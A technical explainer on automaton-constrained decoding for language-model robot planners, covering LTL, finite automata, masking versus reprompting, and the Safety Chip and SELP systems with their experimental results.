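# Automaton-constrained decoding for language-model robot planners

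## How an automaton can limit what a language model writes

Robot task planning turns a goal, such as "put the dishes in the dishwasher", into a sequence of high-level steps that the robot's controllers can carry out. Classical planners do this by searching a symbolic description of the world, which specifies what must hold before each action (its preconditions) and what holds afterwards (its effects). *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between these planners and large language models. A classical planner can guarantee that its plan obeys the encoded rules, but it needs rigid input, and in complicated environments the search can grow exponentially with the number of objects and the length of the plan. A large language model, which is trained to continue text, takes the goal in ordinary words and writes the steps directly, but it doesn't guarantee that they obey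 the rules.

Decoding is the procedure that turns a language model's probabilities into text. Automaton-constrained decoding tries to guarantee that a plan follows given rules while still letting the model write it in ordinary words. A program translates the rules into a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed set of states, and checks the text against it as the model writes. The program allows only text that can still be continued into an acceptable plan.

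### One token at a time

A language model writes a plan one token at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, where tokens may be single characters or longer strings. A sampling procedure draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special end marker. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) describes this loop for program code, and language models generate robot plans the same way. The vocabulary is large (about 248,000 tokens for the Qwen3.5 models), and one action, such as "Goto lab", usually takes several tokens.

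No step in the loop checks the plan against a rule. The model has learnt which words tend to follow which, so its plans mostly have the right vocabulary and a plausible structure, but they can still break an ordering rule. In *Meta-Ctrl*, Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a model that has to load a dishwasher and tries to put the dish in while the door is still closed. The wording of the plan is sensible, but the plan leaves out opening the door. A plan can also include every necessary action and still break a rule. Xu and colleagues describe a robot that must tighten two nuts, the first before the second. A plan that tightens them in the reverse order reaches the goal but violates the constraint.

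Training reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three compact models on verified plans, then trained them further with rewards based on a formal verifier's results, but the models still succeeded on only 70.5 to 76.0 percent of the symbolic planning tasks. The failures include unreadable output and missed goals as well as broken constraints, so not all of them are ordering errors. But a user who needs the rule to hold every time will want something outside the model to enforce it.

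### Writing the rule down

A machine can enforce a rule only if the rule is stated exactly. Systems that constrain robot plans mostly state their rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for rules about the order of events. LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) includes the example "The robot is in the lab." A labelling function maps each state of the robot to a label, the set of propositions that are true in that state, so a moving robot produces a sequence of labels.

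In a small example, a robot starts in a corridor with doors to an office, a washroom and a lab. From any location, it can take the actions "Goto office", "Goto washroom" and "Goto lab". Entering the washroom counts as washing. The atomic propositions are *wash* and *lab*. "Goto office" leads to an empty label, "Goto washroom" to {wash} and "Goto lab" to {lab}.

LTL joins propositions with "not", "and" and "or", and adds operators for time:

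- X p (next): p holds at the next step.
- F p (eventually): p holds now or at some later step.
- G p (always): p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q (until): q holds at some step, now or later, and p holds at every step before that one.

The robot has to wash before it enters the lab, which gives (not lab) U wash: at some step the robot washes, and at no earlier step is it in the lab. It also has to get to the lab, which gives F lab. The whole task is the conjunction

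((not lab) U wash) and F lab.

If the user said that the robot must *end* in the lab, F lab is slightly too weak, because it only requires a visit. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, write this requirement as F(Last and lab), where Last is true only at the final step. The two formulas are equivalent for a robot that stops as soon as it has satisfied the task formula, since the step that completes the task is always the arrival in the lab. If the plan may continue after that step, the robot can satisfy F lab and still end somewhere else.

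A finite plan can permanently break some rules and permanently fulfil others. For example, Tumova and colleagues require their robot never to drive on the epoxy floor, and after one step on the epoxy no continuation can repair the plan. A finite plan can fulfil F lab for good, but no finite beginning can rule it out. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) defines a bad prefix as a finite sequence all of whose infinite continuations violate the formula, and a good prefix as one all of whose infinite continuations satisfy it. A formula is safe if every infinite sequence that violates it has a bad prefix, and co-safe if every infinite sequence that satisfies it has a good prefix.

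The washing rule combines a prohibition with a requirement. Entering the lab unwashed breaks the rule permanently. But "until" also requires the robot to wash eventually, so a robot that idles in the office forever violates the rule too, although no finite beginning of its idling proves it. The formula is therefore co-safe but not safe. The pure prohibition would be "either the robot washes first or it never enters the lab". Combining either version with F lab gives the same result, because the robot must then reach the lab and so must wash first.

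LTL was made for behaviour that never ends, which affects the choice of automaton. The general translation produces a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite sequence if the run passes through accepting states infinitely often. For co-safe formulas, as Tumova and colleagues note, a deterministic finite automaton is enough. The other option is LTLf, a variant of LTL defined on finite sequences. In LTLf, "never drive on the epoxy floor" means "not before the plan ends", and some formulas change meaning. On infinite sequences, GF lab requires the robot to keep returning to the lab, but on finite ones it requires only that the last step be in the lab.

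### The automaton for the washing task

A deterministic finite automaton has five parts, which *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026), a work on robot task and motion planning, writes as

$$\mathcal{D} = \langle Q, 2^{AP}, q_0, \delta, F \rangle .$$

Q is the finite set of states, and q₀ is the initial state. The alphabet 2^AP contains every possible label. For the two propositions wash and lab, these are the empty label, {wash}, {lab} and {wash, lab}. The transition function δ gives the next state for each state and label. F is the set of accepting states here, not the "eventually" operator. Every LTLf formula has such an automaton, which ends in an accepting state on exactly the sequences that satisfy the formula.

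One can find the states by hand with progression, which rewrites the formula after each label into what remains to be done. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) give the rules for finite sequences in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*. For p U q, nothing remains if q holds now, the whole formula remains if only p holds, and the formula becomes false if neither holds.

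The automaton starts with the full washing task. An empty label leaves both parts of the task in place, because the robot is not in the lab and has not washed. The label {wash} satisfies the "until" and leaves F lab. The label {lab} makes the "until" false, which makes the whole conjunction false. The label {wash, lab} satisfies both parts at once. When only F lab remains, any label containing *lab* completes the task, and any other label leaves F lab unchanged. The automaton therefore has four states, one for each possible remainder: the full task, F lab, true (nothing left to do) and false.

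| State | What remains | Goto office | Goto washroom | Goto lab | May the plan stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unwashed (start) | wash first, then reach the lab | unwashed | washed | failed | no |
| washed | reach the lab | washed | washed | done | no |
| done (accepting) | nothing | done | done | done | yes |
| failed | impossible | failed | failed | failed | no |

The automaton accepts the plan "Goto office, Goto washroom, Goto lab". It stays in *unwashed* after the first action, moves to *washed* after the second, and moves to *done* after the third. If the last two actions are swapped, the plan still reads well, but the automaton moves from *unwashed* to *failed* at "Goto lab", and the later visit to the washroom comes too late to help.

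What a decoder needs from the automaton is a verdict on unfinished plans. A completable prefix is the beginning of a plan that some continuation turns into a plan the automaton accepts. For a set L of acceptable texts, Mündler and colleagues define the set of such beginnings as

$$L^p = \{\, s \mid \exists s' : s \circ s' \in L \,\},$$

where s ∘ s′ is s followed by s′, and s′ may be empty. They point out that an ordinary checker cannot supply this verdict, because it only judges whole texts. It would turn down "Goto office" and "Goto lab" alike, since neither is a finished plan, although the first is a harmless start and the second is a fatal one. The automaton separates them. A prefix is completable exactly when some path leads from the state it has reached to an accepting state, and a program can work this out for every state before the model writes a word. Here the answer is yes for *unwashed*,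 *washed* and *done*, and no for *failed*.

The permitted actions follow from the table. In *unwashed*, the robot may go to the office or the washroom but not to the lab. In *washed* and *done*, it may go anywhere. The model may write its end marker only in *done*.

Winkler and colleagues refine the verdict into four. A formula can be permanently satisfied (*done*), permanently violated (*failed*), currently violated but still repairable (*unwashed* and *washed*), or currently satisfied but still breakable. The washing task has no state of the last kind unless F lab is replaced with F(Last and lab), which requires the robot to be in the lab at the last step. The plan can then stop in *done* while the robot is in the lab, but if the robot leaves, it drops back to *washed*, where the plan can't stop.

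A plan can remain completable without ever being finished. A robot could move between corridor-side doors forever, writing "Goto office" each time, and the automaton would stay in *unwashed*. In practice every model writes under a length limit, so the test should take that limit into account. Asadulaev (2026) does this for structured text such as JSON records in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*. The method computes the fewest tokens needed to reach a valid ending from each state, and permits a token only if such an ending still fits within the limit. Under tight limits, all 90 outputs were valid with this rule, compared with 3 of 90 without it. In the washing task, *unwashed* is two actions from the end and *washed* is one. With a limit of three actions, a robot that has used its first on the office must use its second on the washroom.

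### A path in the automaton may not exist in the world

The table above omits the fourth label, {wash, lab}. The automaton has a transition for it, directly from *unwashed* to *done*, which is the shortest accepting path. No robot can take this transition, because the washroom and the lab are different rooms and the robot would have to be in both at once.

This does no harm in the plain washing task, because the robot can always go through the washroom, but it does when the task has a deadline. For example, the robot might also have to be in the lab by its second step, and the model might begin with "Goto office". The robot must then be in the lab at the next step and have washed by then, so only the label {wash, lab} would satisfy the task. The automaton contains a path with that label, so the prefix counts as completable. At the next step, however, "Goto washroom" and "Goto office" both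 miss the deadline, and "Goto lab" takes the robot into the lab unwashed. The decoder should have rejected "Goto office" at the first step, because it must now forbid every action.

Robotics researchers encountered this problem well before language models wrote plans. *STyLuS* (2018), a planning method for large teams of robots, treats a transition as feasible only if the robots' model can generate its label. A label that puts one robot in two separate regions at once is infeasible. *Reactive Temporal Logic Planning for Multiple Robots in Unknown Occupancy Grid Maps* (2020) deletes infeasible transitions from the automaton. *Planning with SiMBA* (2022) uses a map of which regions adjoin one another to remove labels and transitions that the geometry rules out. This pruning is enough in the deadline example. Without {wash, lab}, the state after "Goto office" has no path to acceptance, so the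 test gives the right answer.

Deleting impossible labels is not always enough. If the task has no deadline but the office door locks behind the robot, the robot can produce the labels {wash} and {lab}, but not from inside the office. After "Goto office", even a pruned automaton is still in state *unwashed* and has a path onward through the washroom. To catch this case, the test must account for the robot's location.

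The general solution is a product of two machines. One is the automaton. The other is a model of the world, a transition system with a finite set of states S and a function R that gives the state each action leads to. The states of the product are pairs (s, q), with s a state of the world and q a state of the automaton, and an action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) when

$$s' = R(s, a) \quad\text{and}\quad q' = \delta(q, L(s')),$$

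where L is now the labelling function. (Tumova and colleagues feed the automaton the label of the state the robot is leaving, which shifts the reading by one step.) A prefix is completable in the sense that matters when a path leads from its pair to a pair whose automaton state is accepting. With the locking door, (office, unwashed) has no way out to such a pair, so the product excludes "Goto office" at the start. Four places and four automaton states make sixteen pairs, and in the original world without the lock the robot can reach ten of them. Realistic scenes multiply much larger numbers.

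The formula can also include a model of the world. De Giacomo and Vardi express an action's precondition as G((X A) → p), which means that whenever the next step executes A, p must hold now. For the dishwasher, p would be "the robot is holding the dish and the door is open". Other formulas state the action's effects, require exactly one action per step, and keep everything the action does not affect unchanged. The automaton for the conjunction of these formulas then tracks the state of the world in its own states.

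Not all systems that constrain language models check proposed actions against the product. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) includes the robot's transition function in its definition of a correct plan, but the test it describes for a proposed action looks for a path in the automaton alone. Even a plan checked against the product can fail if the model of the world is wrong. For example, if the office door locks and R omits this, the robot can get stuck in the office while following a formally verified plan.

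### Where the check can sit

A planner can apply the same automaton at several stages, from when the model computes token probabilities to when the robot moves. The later the automaton detects a violation, the more work has already gone into producing or executing the plan.

The earliest place to apply the automaton is inside the decoder, by masking, which sets the probability of every forbidden continuation to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. For example, suppose the robot is in the state *unwashed*, and the model has just written "Goto" and assigns probabilities of 0.7 to the lab, 0.2 to the office and 0.1 to the washroom. Masking removes the lab and raises the office to 0.67 and the washroom to 0.33. A decoder can compute the whole mask in advance. Alternatively, as in the loop that Mündler and colleagues use, it can draw a token, test it and, if it fails, set its probability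 to zero and draw again from the same distribution, without running the model again. Because action names span several tokens, the decoder tests whether each token can still lead to a permitted action. Masking guarantees that the text so far can still be completed into an accepted plan, but it scales all permitted continuations by the same factor, so in this example the most likely move is a detour to the office. Lookahead refines masking by weighting each permitted continuation by an estimate of how likely it is to end in an accepted plan. Both methods need access to the model's probabilities, which a company that sells a model as a service may not offer.

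Action-by-action rejection needs only the model's output text. The model proposes a complete action, a program checks it against the automaton, and if it fails, the program prompts the model for another. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) applies this method outside robotics, to software agents under LTL constraints. Some systems first add an explanation of the violation to the model's input, which is called reprompting. Wu and colleagues contrast reprompting with their own masking, which gives a forbidden action probability zero so that the model cannot choose it at that step. After reprompting, the model may propose a forbidden action such as "Goto lab" again, and each attempt requires another run of the model.

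In whole-plan rejection, the model writes a complete plan, a checker tests it, and the model writes another if it fails. The checker can be thorough because it has the whole plan. The verifier in *SLoSa* checks in a fixed order whether the output parses, whether every action's precondition holds, whether the plan obeys the safety constraints and whether it reaches the goal. The first failure determines the plan's error category. The plan "Goto lab, Goto washroom, Goto lab" would pass the first two tests and fail the third. Repeated drafting wastes tokens and time. If one draft in ten passes and the drafts are independent, the model writes ten plans on average to produce one that passes. Xu and colleagues give this waste as a reason to train a better planner rather than rely on the verifier alone.

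Constraints can also be checked at the last stage, execution. *Temporal Logic Task Allocation in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2021) leaves some constraints out of planning and checks them while the robots carry out the plan, which keeps the planning problem small. Winkler and colleagues study monitors that follow a running system and report a violation as early as possible. A monitor can respond to what actually happened, including the locked door that the model of the world left out. For some rules, however, even the earliest report comes too late, because the unwashed robot is already in the lab when the automaton enters *failed*. To prevent such a violation, the monitor has to test each action before the robot performs it, which amounts to action-by-action rejection with better information.

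### What to compare

All these arrangements can produce a plan that the automaton accepts, so acceptance alone hardly distinguishes them. They differ in plan quality, which covers whether the plan reaches the goal and how efficiently. "Goto office, Goto office, Goto washroom, Goto lab" and the two-action plan both satisfy the washing formula, and any automaton built from that formula accepts both without ranking the shorter one higher. Wu and colleagues therefore score efficiency, the time the robot takes to complete its task, separately from safety, which they define as compliance with the user's command.

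Planning time is how long the method takes to produce a plan, including building the automaton, computing masks, and rerunning the model after a rejection. It does not determine how long the robot takes to carry out the plan.

Faithfulness to intent is whether the plan does what the user meant. It is the hardest of the three to measure because the automaton checks the plan only against the formula. The washing formula requires one wash before the first entry. A robot that washes, works in the lab, goes to the office and walks back into the lab without washing again satisfies it. If the user runs a clean room and wanted the robot to wash before every entry, the automaton will still accept that plan, and so will each of the four checks above.

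## Safety Chip: checking each action and asking the model again

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes Safety Chip, a system from Brown University that adds safety checks to an existing robot planner. A person writes safety rules in English, a language model translates them into LTL, the person checks that the formulas are correct, and a program turns them into an automaton. The program then checks every action the planner proposes. If an action fails, a language model explains why, the program adds the explanation to the planner's prompt, and the planner tries again. The planner receives the rules only through these explanations.

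### From English rules to a checked formula

The translator handles each rule separately and needs no training, only prompts with worked examples. One prompt picks out the phrases that refer to objects or places. The program matches each phrase to the most similar name in a list of known objects, and a second prompt translates the sentence with letters in place of the names. "Don't pick up A before putting B in C" becomes

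(not is_grabbed(A)) U is_in(B, C),

and the program then puts the names back. It joins the finished formulas with "and".

This formula, which Yang and colleagues use to illustrate the translator, is stricter than the sentence because, as in the washing rule, "until" also requires the robot to put B in C at some point. Most of their other ordering rules use "weak until", written W, which states only the prohibition, since p W q also holds if p stays true forever.

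A reader who knows LTL can spot such differences, and Yang and colleagues assume that the person checking the formulas knows it. They argue that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one, citing *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a multi-year study of how people misunderstand LTL. Their translation prompt contains an error that an expert ought to catch. It pairs "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" with a formula that has the right propositions in the wrong order, so it forbids picking up A before going to B.

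There is some evidence that people miss errors in temporal logic. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people specifications in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that adds numerical thresholds and time intervals. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied a specification would win a game of capture the flag. They chose among three answers and were right 45 percent of the time on average. They also leaned towards approval, and were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed a losing plan. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

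That task was harder than the one in Safety Chip, where an expert compares one short formula with one English sentence. Siu and colleagues themselves summarise *Little Tricky Logic* as finding many errors in translation from English to LTL but good performance in the other direction. Human checking therefore looks reasonable for single formulas. The case for it is weaker when a safety engineer goes on to ask whether ten correct formulas together keep the robot safe.

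### One violation, from rejection to new action

The monitor, the part of the program that runs the automaton, tracks whether each proposition is true during and between actions. It accepts an action if all the resulting changes are valid and the plan can still be completed according to the automaton. It lets the planner stop only in an accepting state.

Yang and colleagues show a complete run in which a robot must deliver a book to the bookshelf under ten rules. One rule requires the robot to turn on the coffee machine before it picks up the book. After the robot reaches the bedside table and finds the book, the planner proposes "grab book". Both is_grabbed(book) and is_switchedon(coffee_machine) are false. Grabbing the book would make the first true while the second stayed false. That would break the rule permanently, so the monitor rejects the action.

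The program then prompts a language model to explain why the action was rejected. The prompt contains the ten rules in English, the actions so far, the rejected action, and the truth values before and after each step, with the last set labelled as a violation. The automaton has already determined that the action is unsafe, so the model only has to put the violation into words. Yang and colleagues consider language models too unreliable to judge safety themselves. The resulting explanation is that the robot can't pick up the book because the coffee machine is still off. The program appends this to the planner's prompt as an error message, followed by a phrase that introduces a corrected plan.

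The planner now proposes walking to the coffee machine, and the monitor accepts. The robot touches the machine, which apparently turns it on, then walks back to the bedside table and grabs the book. The plan is safe but inefficient, because the robot goes to the bedside table twice. The first trip broke no rule, so the monitor allowed it, and the planner did not yet have information about the coffee machine.

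At the end of the run, an incomplete explanation leads to one extra round but no violation. The robot's first walk to the bedside table took it past the lamp and through the hallway, and the monitor recorded the walk as seven successive states. Under the rules, a robot that has been in the hallway must later visit the television and the statue. After the robot delivers the book, the planner proposes to stop and the monitor rejects the proposal. The explanation includes the television and some mail that the robot must also deliver, but omits the statue. The planner deals with the mail and the television, then proposes to stop again, and the monitor rejects that proposal too.

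### Why rejection alone is not enough

Yang and colleagues say that their monitor "masks" unsafe actions, but it acts after the planner has proposed a complete action, so in the terms used here it performs action-by-action rejection. They point out that rejection gives the planner no new information. Its probabilities stay the same, so it will probably propose something similar. Reprompting changes the input. In the notation of the published conference version, the distribution for the new action t′ᵢ goes from

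$$P(t'_i \mid l_{agent}, T_{i-1}) \quad\text{to}\quad P(t'_i \mid l_{agent}, T_{i-1}, l_A),$$

where l_agent is what the planner already has in its prompt, T_{i−1} is the accepted plan so far, and l_A is the explanation. In their robot experiment they set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it pick its most likely output every time. With an unchanged prompt it would simply repeat the rejected action.

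The Safety Chip experiments didn't test the loop without explanations, but an earlier system from the same laboratory gives an idea of their effect. In *CAPE*, Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022) checked the preconditions of actions, such as having a free hand before grabbing something, and compared several responses to a failure. In VirtualHome, a household simulator, a planner that tried alternative actions without feedback needed an average of 7.67 corrections per plan. Telling the model only that the action had failed reduced this to 1.08, and adding the cause reduced it to 0.72, so most of the reduction came from reporting the failure itself.

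Telling the model why a plan failed made more difference on a real robot. When the model received only the failure message, 75 percent of plans were executable and human judges rated 18 percent as correct. When it was also given the cause, 100 percent were executable and 32 percent were rated correct. The test covered only twelve combinations of task and scene.

Asking again also keeps a robot working where a plain stop would end the task. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts violations from probabilities instead of checking an LTL formula. Without the monitor, a simulated household agent completed 59 percent of its tasks and broke a safety rule in 41 percent of cases. When the monitor asked the agent to reconsider, completion fell to 48 percent, which was still much higher than when the monitor halted the agent at the same threshold. Unsafe behaviour fell by about two thirds.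 Under its assumptions, Safety Chip prevents the remaining such violations too, because it also checks each new proposal against the automaton.

### The experiments

Yang and colleagues tested Safety Chip on 20 household tasks in VirtualHome, each with five rules that the robot could satisfy while completing the task. They increased the number of rules applied from one to five and used GPT-4 for all the language work. The rules in the "Four Room" set concern only the order and number of visits to rooms. The "Mobile Manipulation" set adds rules about objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it, and its homes contain 105 objects on average.

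The experiments compared a base planner that was not given the rules, the same planner with the rules in its prompt, and the base planner with Safety Chip. A run was successful if the simulator could execute the plan and the final state matched the goal. It was safe if the robot never entered an invalid state of the automaton, so a run could meet either criterion without meeting the other.

| System | Four Room: success | Four Room: safety | Mobile Manipulation: success | Mobile Manipulation: safety |
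|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base planner | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

With the original rules in its prompt, the planner reached the goal every time but broke a rule in 44 percent of runs. Clearer wording barely helped, so ambiguous English was not the main problem. Having people check the formulas made a large difference. Without that check, mistranslated rules allowed some violations and blocked good plans. In the Four Room set, Safety Chip then finished fewer tasks than the planner that ignored the rules.

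The experiment's setup guaranteed the 100 percent safety rate. The automaton that blocks unsafe actions also defines which states are unsafe, and the simulator supplies perfect truth values, so only a bug could have lowered the score. The success rate is more informative, because a monitor could have kept the robot safe by stopping it from doing anything. But the tasks were easy, because each prompt included an example that stated the same goal in different words and gave the correct action sequence. The planner only had to depart from that sequence where the rules required it.

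The second experiment used Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in a room with 23 objects and landmarks. Each system ran two tasks twice, with up to ten rules per task. Yang and colleagues added Code as Policies to the comparison, in which the language model writes a Python program for the robot.

| System | Success | Safety, all runs | Safety, fewer than five rules | Safety, more than five rules |
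|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 53% | 55% | 70% | 40% |
| Rules in the prompt | 98% | 34% | 75% | 0% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. The other two systems tried to finish the task anyway and broke the rules, while Safety Chip aborted without entering an unsafe state. Two tasks is a small sample, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Newer models probably follow a list of ten written rules much better, so the gap may now be smaller.

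### What the guarantee assumes

Yang and colleagues claim that the monitor can detect any violation in advance if the truth values and the transition model are perfect and a person has verified the formula. In their book task, the transition model has to include the rooms the robot passes through, because one of the ten rules allows at most three visits to the hallway. If the model recorded only the destination of each walk, the automaton would undercount those visits.

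Even with a correct count, the robot may get stuck, because the monitor looks for a path only in the automaton. This is the same problem as with the locking office door. A robot that has used up its three hallway visits may have no other way to reach the television.

The guarantee is also weaker for duties than for prohibitions. In an earlier workshop version, Yang and colleagues report that the system never executed an unsafe action and failed only when the model never proposed a safe one. A robot that gets stuck still obeys a rule such as "never pick up the phone". But if the rule is to close the fridge after opening it, the monitor can only keep the plan from ending. It can't make the planner propose closing the door, so the fridge may stay open.

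### What the loop offers and what it costs

Like other forms of action-by-action rejection, Safety Chip works with a closed model. It can also monitor a planner that isn't a language model, stopping the robot before it enters an unsafe state. Its explanation of why an action was rejected can help the planner find a remedy, whereas masking "grab book" would not have favoured the coffee machine over the other permitted actions.

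Each rejection adds two model calls, one to explain the rejection and one to propose another action. In the book task, the planner made 18 accepted proposals, including the final stop, and four rejected ones, so the rejections added eight calls. Each error message also lengthens the prompt. Translating each rule takes two more prompts, but only once, before planning starts. Yang and colleagues report no call counts or planning times for their experiments, though Wu and colleagues later timed Safety Chip against SELP. Nothing in the loop itself guarantees that it will end. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) describes a robot that also calls its model again after an unsafe movement command, but limits the number of failures allowed.

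### Later systems that kept the loop

The closest successor is *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), which is built around GPT-4.1. An automaton checks each proposed action. If the action breaks a rule, the planner receives the broken rule and chooses again. The main change is that a second language model reads finished runs and proposes new rules, mostly to prevent wasted effort. One such rule forbids crafting a wooden pickaxe when the agent already has one.

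On 100 simulated household tasks, LogicGuard raised completion from 47 to 72 percent. Part of the gain may come from extra attempts, since the rule-writing model worked on failed tasks for up to two rounds. When the agent had to mine a diamond in the video game Minecraft, failed actions fell from 23 to 4.5 percent. The automaton blocked 15 percent of actions there, a rough guide to how often such a loop has to query the model again. LogicGuard drops a rule that blocks the planner too many times. That makes sense for efficiency rules guessed by a model, but it would defeat the purpose of a safety rule that a person has checked.

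Other systems changed a different part of the loop. *SafeMind* (2025) keeps the check and the replanning but has a language model judge whether the actions meet the constraint, a task for which Yang and colleagues thought language models unreliable. RoboGuard, from *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), keeps temporal logic but doesn't rely on the model to produce a better plan when asked again. According to the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), it computes a minimal repair of the unsafe plan, and it cut unsafe executions from over 90 percent to under 2.5 percent. *SafeInferCom* (2026) gives feedback earlier, while the model is still writing out the reasoning that precedes its answer. It turns parts of that reasoning into candidate plans, checks them with a formal verifier, and uses the results to steer the rest of the reasoning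 or to end it once a valid plan is found.

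## SELP: removing forbidden actions while the plan is written

After each rejected action, Safety Chip has to call its language model again with a longer prompt, because it doesn't change the model's probabilities. SELP (Safe Efficient LLM Planner) edits those probabilities directly. Wu and colleagues built it at Purdue University around Llama2-7b, a small model with open weights. When the model proposes an action that would make the rules impossible to satisfy, SELP removes that action from the options for the current step and draws another from the remaining ones.

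The system has three parts. A translator samples many candidate LTL formulas for the user's command and chooses one with the meaning that most of them share. A planner, which is a language model fine-tuned on fast plans, supplies probabilities, and a decoder edits them to enforce the formula.

### One step of the decoder

A program first converts the formula into an automaton. Wu and colleagues use Büchi automata but restrict themselves to co-safe formulas, so a plan has satisfied its formula as soon as it reaches an accepting state. For each step of the plan, SELP then does the following:

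1. The model reads the description of the environment, the task and the actions chosen so far (together called I) and writes an action string aᵢ.
2. The program advances the automaton from its current state to qᵢ = δ(qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ).
3. The program looks for a path from qᵢ to any accepting state.
4. If there is a path, the action joins the plan. If there is none, the program sets p(aᵢ | I) to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one, and draws again.

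Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that must not visit landmark A before landmark B. The model has written "Goto" and gives A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04, which leaves 0.02 for everything else. It draws A. This moves the automaton to a state with no path to acceptance, so the program sets A to zero and divides the other probabilities by their sum, 0.25. B rises to 0.76 and D to 0.16. The model then draws B, which leaves a path to acceptance, so the program adds "Goto B_landmark" to the plan.

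So SELP also runs a check-and-resample loop, much like Safety Chip's, but between draws it changes the probabilities instead of the prompt. If A_ok is the set of permitted actions, the action that finally joins the plan has the distribution

$$p'(a) = \frac{p(a \mid I)}{\sum_{b \in A_{ok}} p(b \mid I)}, \qquad a \in A_{ok}.$$

Testing actions on demand saves some checks but gives the same distribution as a mask computed in advance, because deleting an action doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the others.

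The deletion makes SELP faster. If A is the only forbidden landmark in the example, SELP needs 1.75 draws on average and never more than two. Without the deletion, it would keep drawing from the original probabilities and need four draws on average.

Wu and colleagues don't explain how their program handles place names that span several tokens. The formula sets the probability of a whole action string to zero, but the example treats each place name as a single token. A real tokenizer may split "black_room" and "blue_room" into several tokens and start both names with the same one, so banning that first token would ban both rooms.

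### Two plans and five rules

In the SELP paper's main example of what the test catches, a drone must visit seven rooms (orange, green, black, purple, red, yellow and blue), and five rules restrict the order. Without an automaton, GPT-4 plans yellow, red, green, purple, black, white, orange, blue. SELP plans yellow, red, purple, orange, green, black, white, blue. Both routes cover all seven rooms and add the white room, which the fifth rule makes useful.

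| Rule | GPT-4's plan | SELP's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. After red, visit green and black later | kept (red 2nd, green 3rd, black 5th) | kept (red 2nd, green 5th, black 6th) |
| 2. After blue, never visit black or orange | kept (blue is last) | kept (blue is last) |
| 3. Don't visit black before orange | broken (black 5th, orange 7th) | kept (orange 4th, black 6th) |
| 4. After green, visit purple or blue but not both | broken (green 3rd, purple 4th, blue 8th) | kept (only blue follows green) |
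| 5. Straight after black, go to cyan or white | kept (white 6th) | kept (white 7th) |

GPT-4's plan first breaks an individual rule at step 5, when the drone enters the black room without having been in the orange one. But the plan could no longer succeed after step 3, when the drone goes to the green room before visiting either purple or blue. The task requires both, and rule 4 now allows only one of them. Step 3 breaks no single rule, so a checker that tested each rule separately would allow it. The automaton for the whole conjunction has no path to acceptance after "Goto green_room", so SELP would delete that action. SELP's own plan starts with the same two rooms but goes to purple third.

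The example's formula for rule 4 also probably contains a misprint. It begins "G green_room → …", and by the usual conventions the G applies only to "green_room". The rule then applies only to a drone that never leaves the green room, and GPT-4's plan satisfies it. The intended formula is presumably G(green_room → …), where the G covers the whole implication, but a decoder would enforce either formula just as strictly.

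### Teaching the planner to be fast

By a direct count, the five rules still permit 196 of the 5,040 orders in which the drone could visit the seven rooms once each, with a stop in the white or cyan room after the black one. The automaton accepts all 196, though some send the drone up and down the building far more than others. Wu and colleagues rely on training to make the plans faster.

To make training examples, SELP joins a task formula with several constraint formulas and builds an automaton for the result. A brute-force search collects action sequences that the automaton accepts, and SELP simulates each one to time the robot and keeps the fastest. The planner learns to reproduce these fastest sequences through standard training, which raises the probability of each correct next token. SELP trains the drone planner on 37,079 pairs of commands and plans from 1,159 building layouts, and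 a second planner for a robot arm on 29,037 pairs from 1,000 layouts.

The automaton therefore filters the examples during training and the model's actions during planning. In a simulation of the seven-room task, the route from the trained planner took 359.56 seconds, while a route from the untrained planner took 551.86 seconds. Both routes were safe because the same decoder produced them.

### The two test sets and what "safety" measures

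Wu and colleagues built two datasets because they found the existing ones too simple or too dependent on household common sense. In DroneNav, a drone visits a set of places in a three- or four-storey building with twelve rooms. In TabletopManip, a robot arm moves coloured blocks from four racks into boxes, under rules such as not moving the red block until the white one is in place. Each test set has 500 items across 100 layouts that the planners did not see in training, and each task has one to five constraints.

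The automata average 354 states for the drone tasks and 338 for the arm. Most of these states are needed to keep track of what the robot has already done. Visiting seven rooms in any order requires 2⁷ = 128 states, one for each set of rooms visited so far, even before any rules are added.

To produce the test commands, a grammar generated random formulas, a program turned them into stiff English, and GPT-4 rephrased the result, so no human user wrote any of them. The fine-tuned planners had been trained on tens of thousands of tasks made in nearly the same way, while the general-purpose models were given three worked examples in their prompts. Part of SELP's lead comes from this greater exposure to tasks like those in the test.

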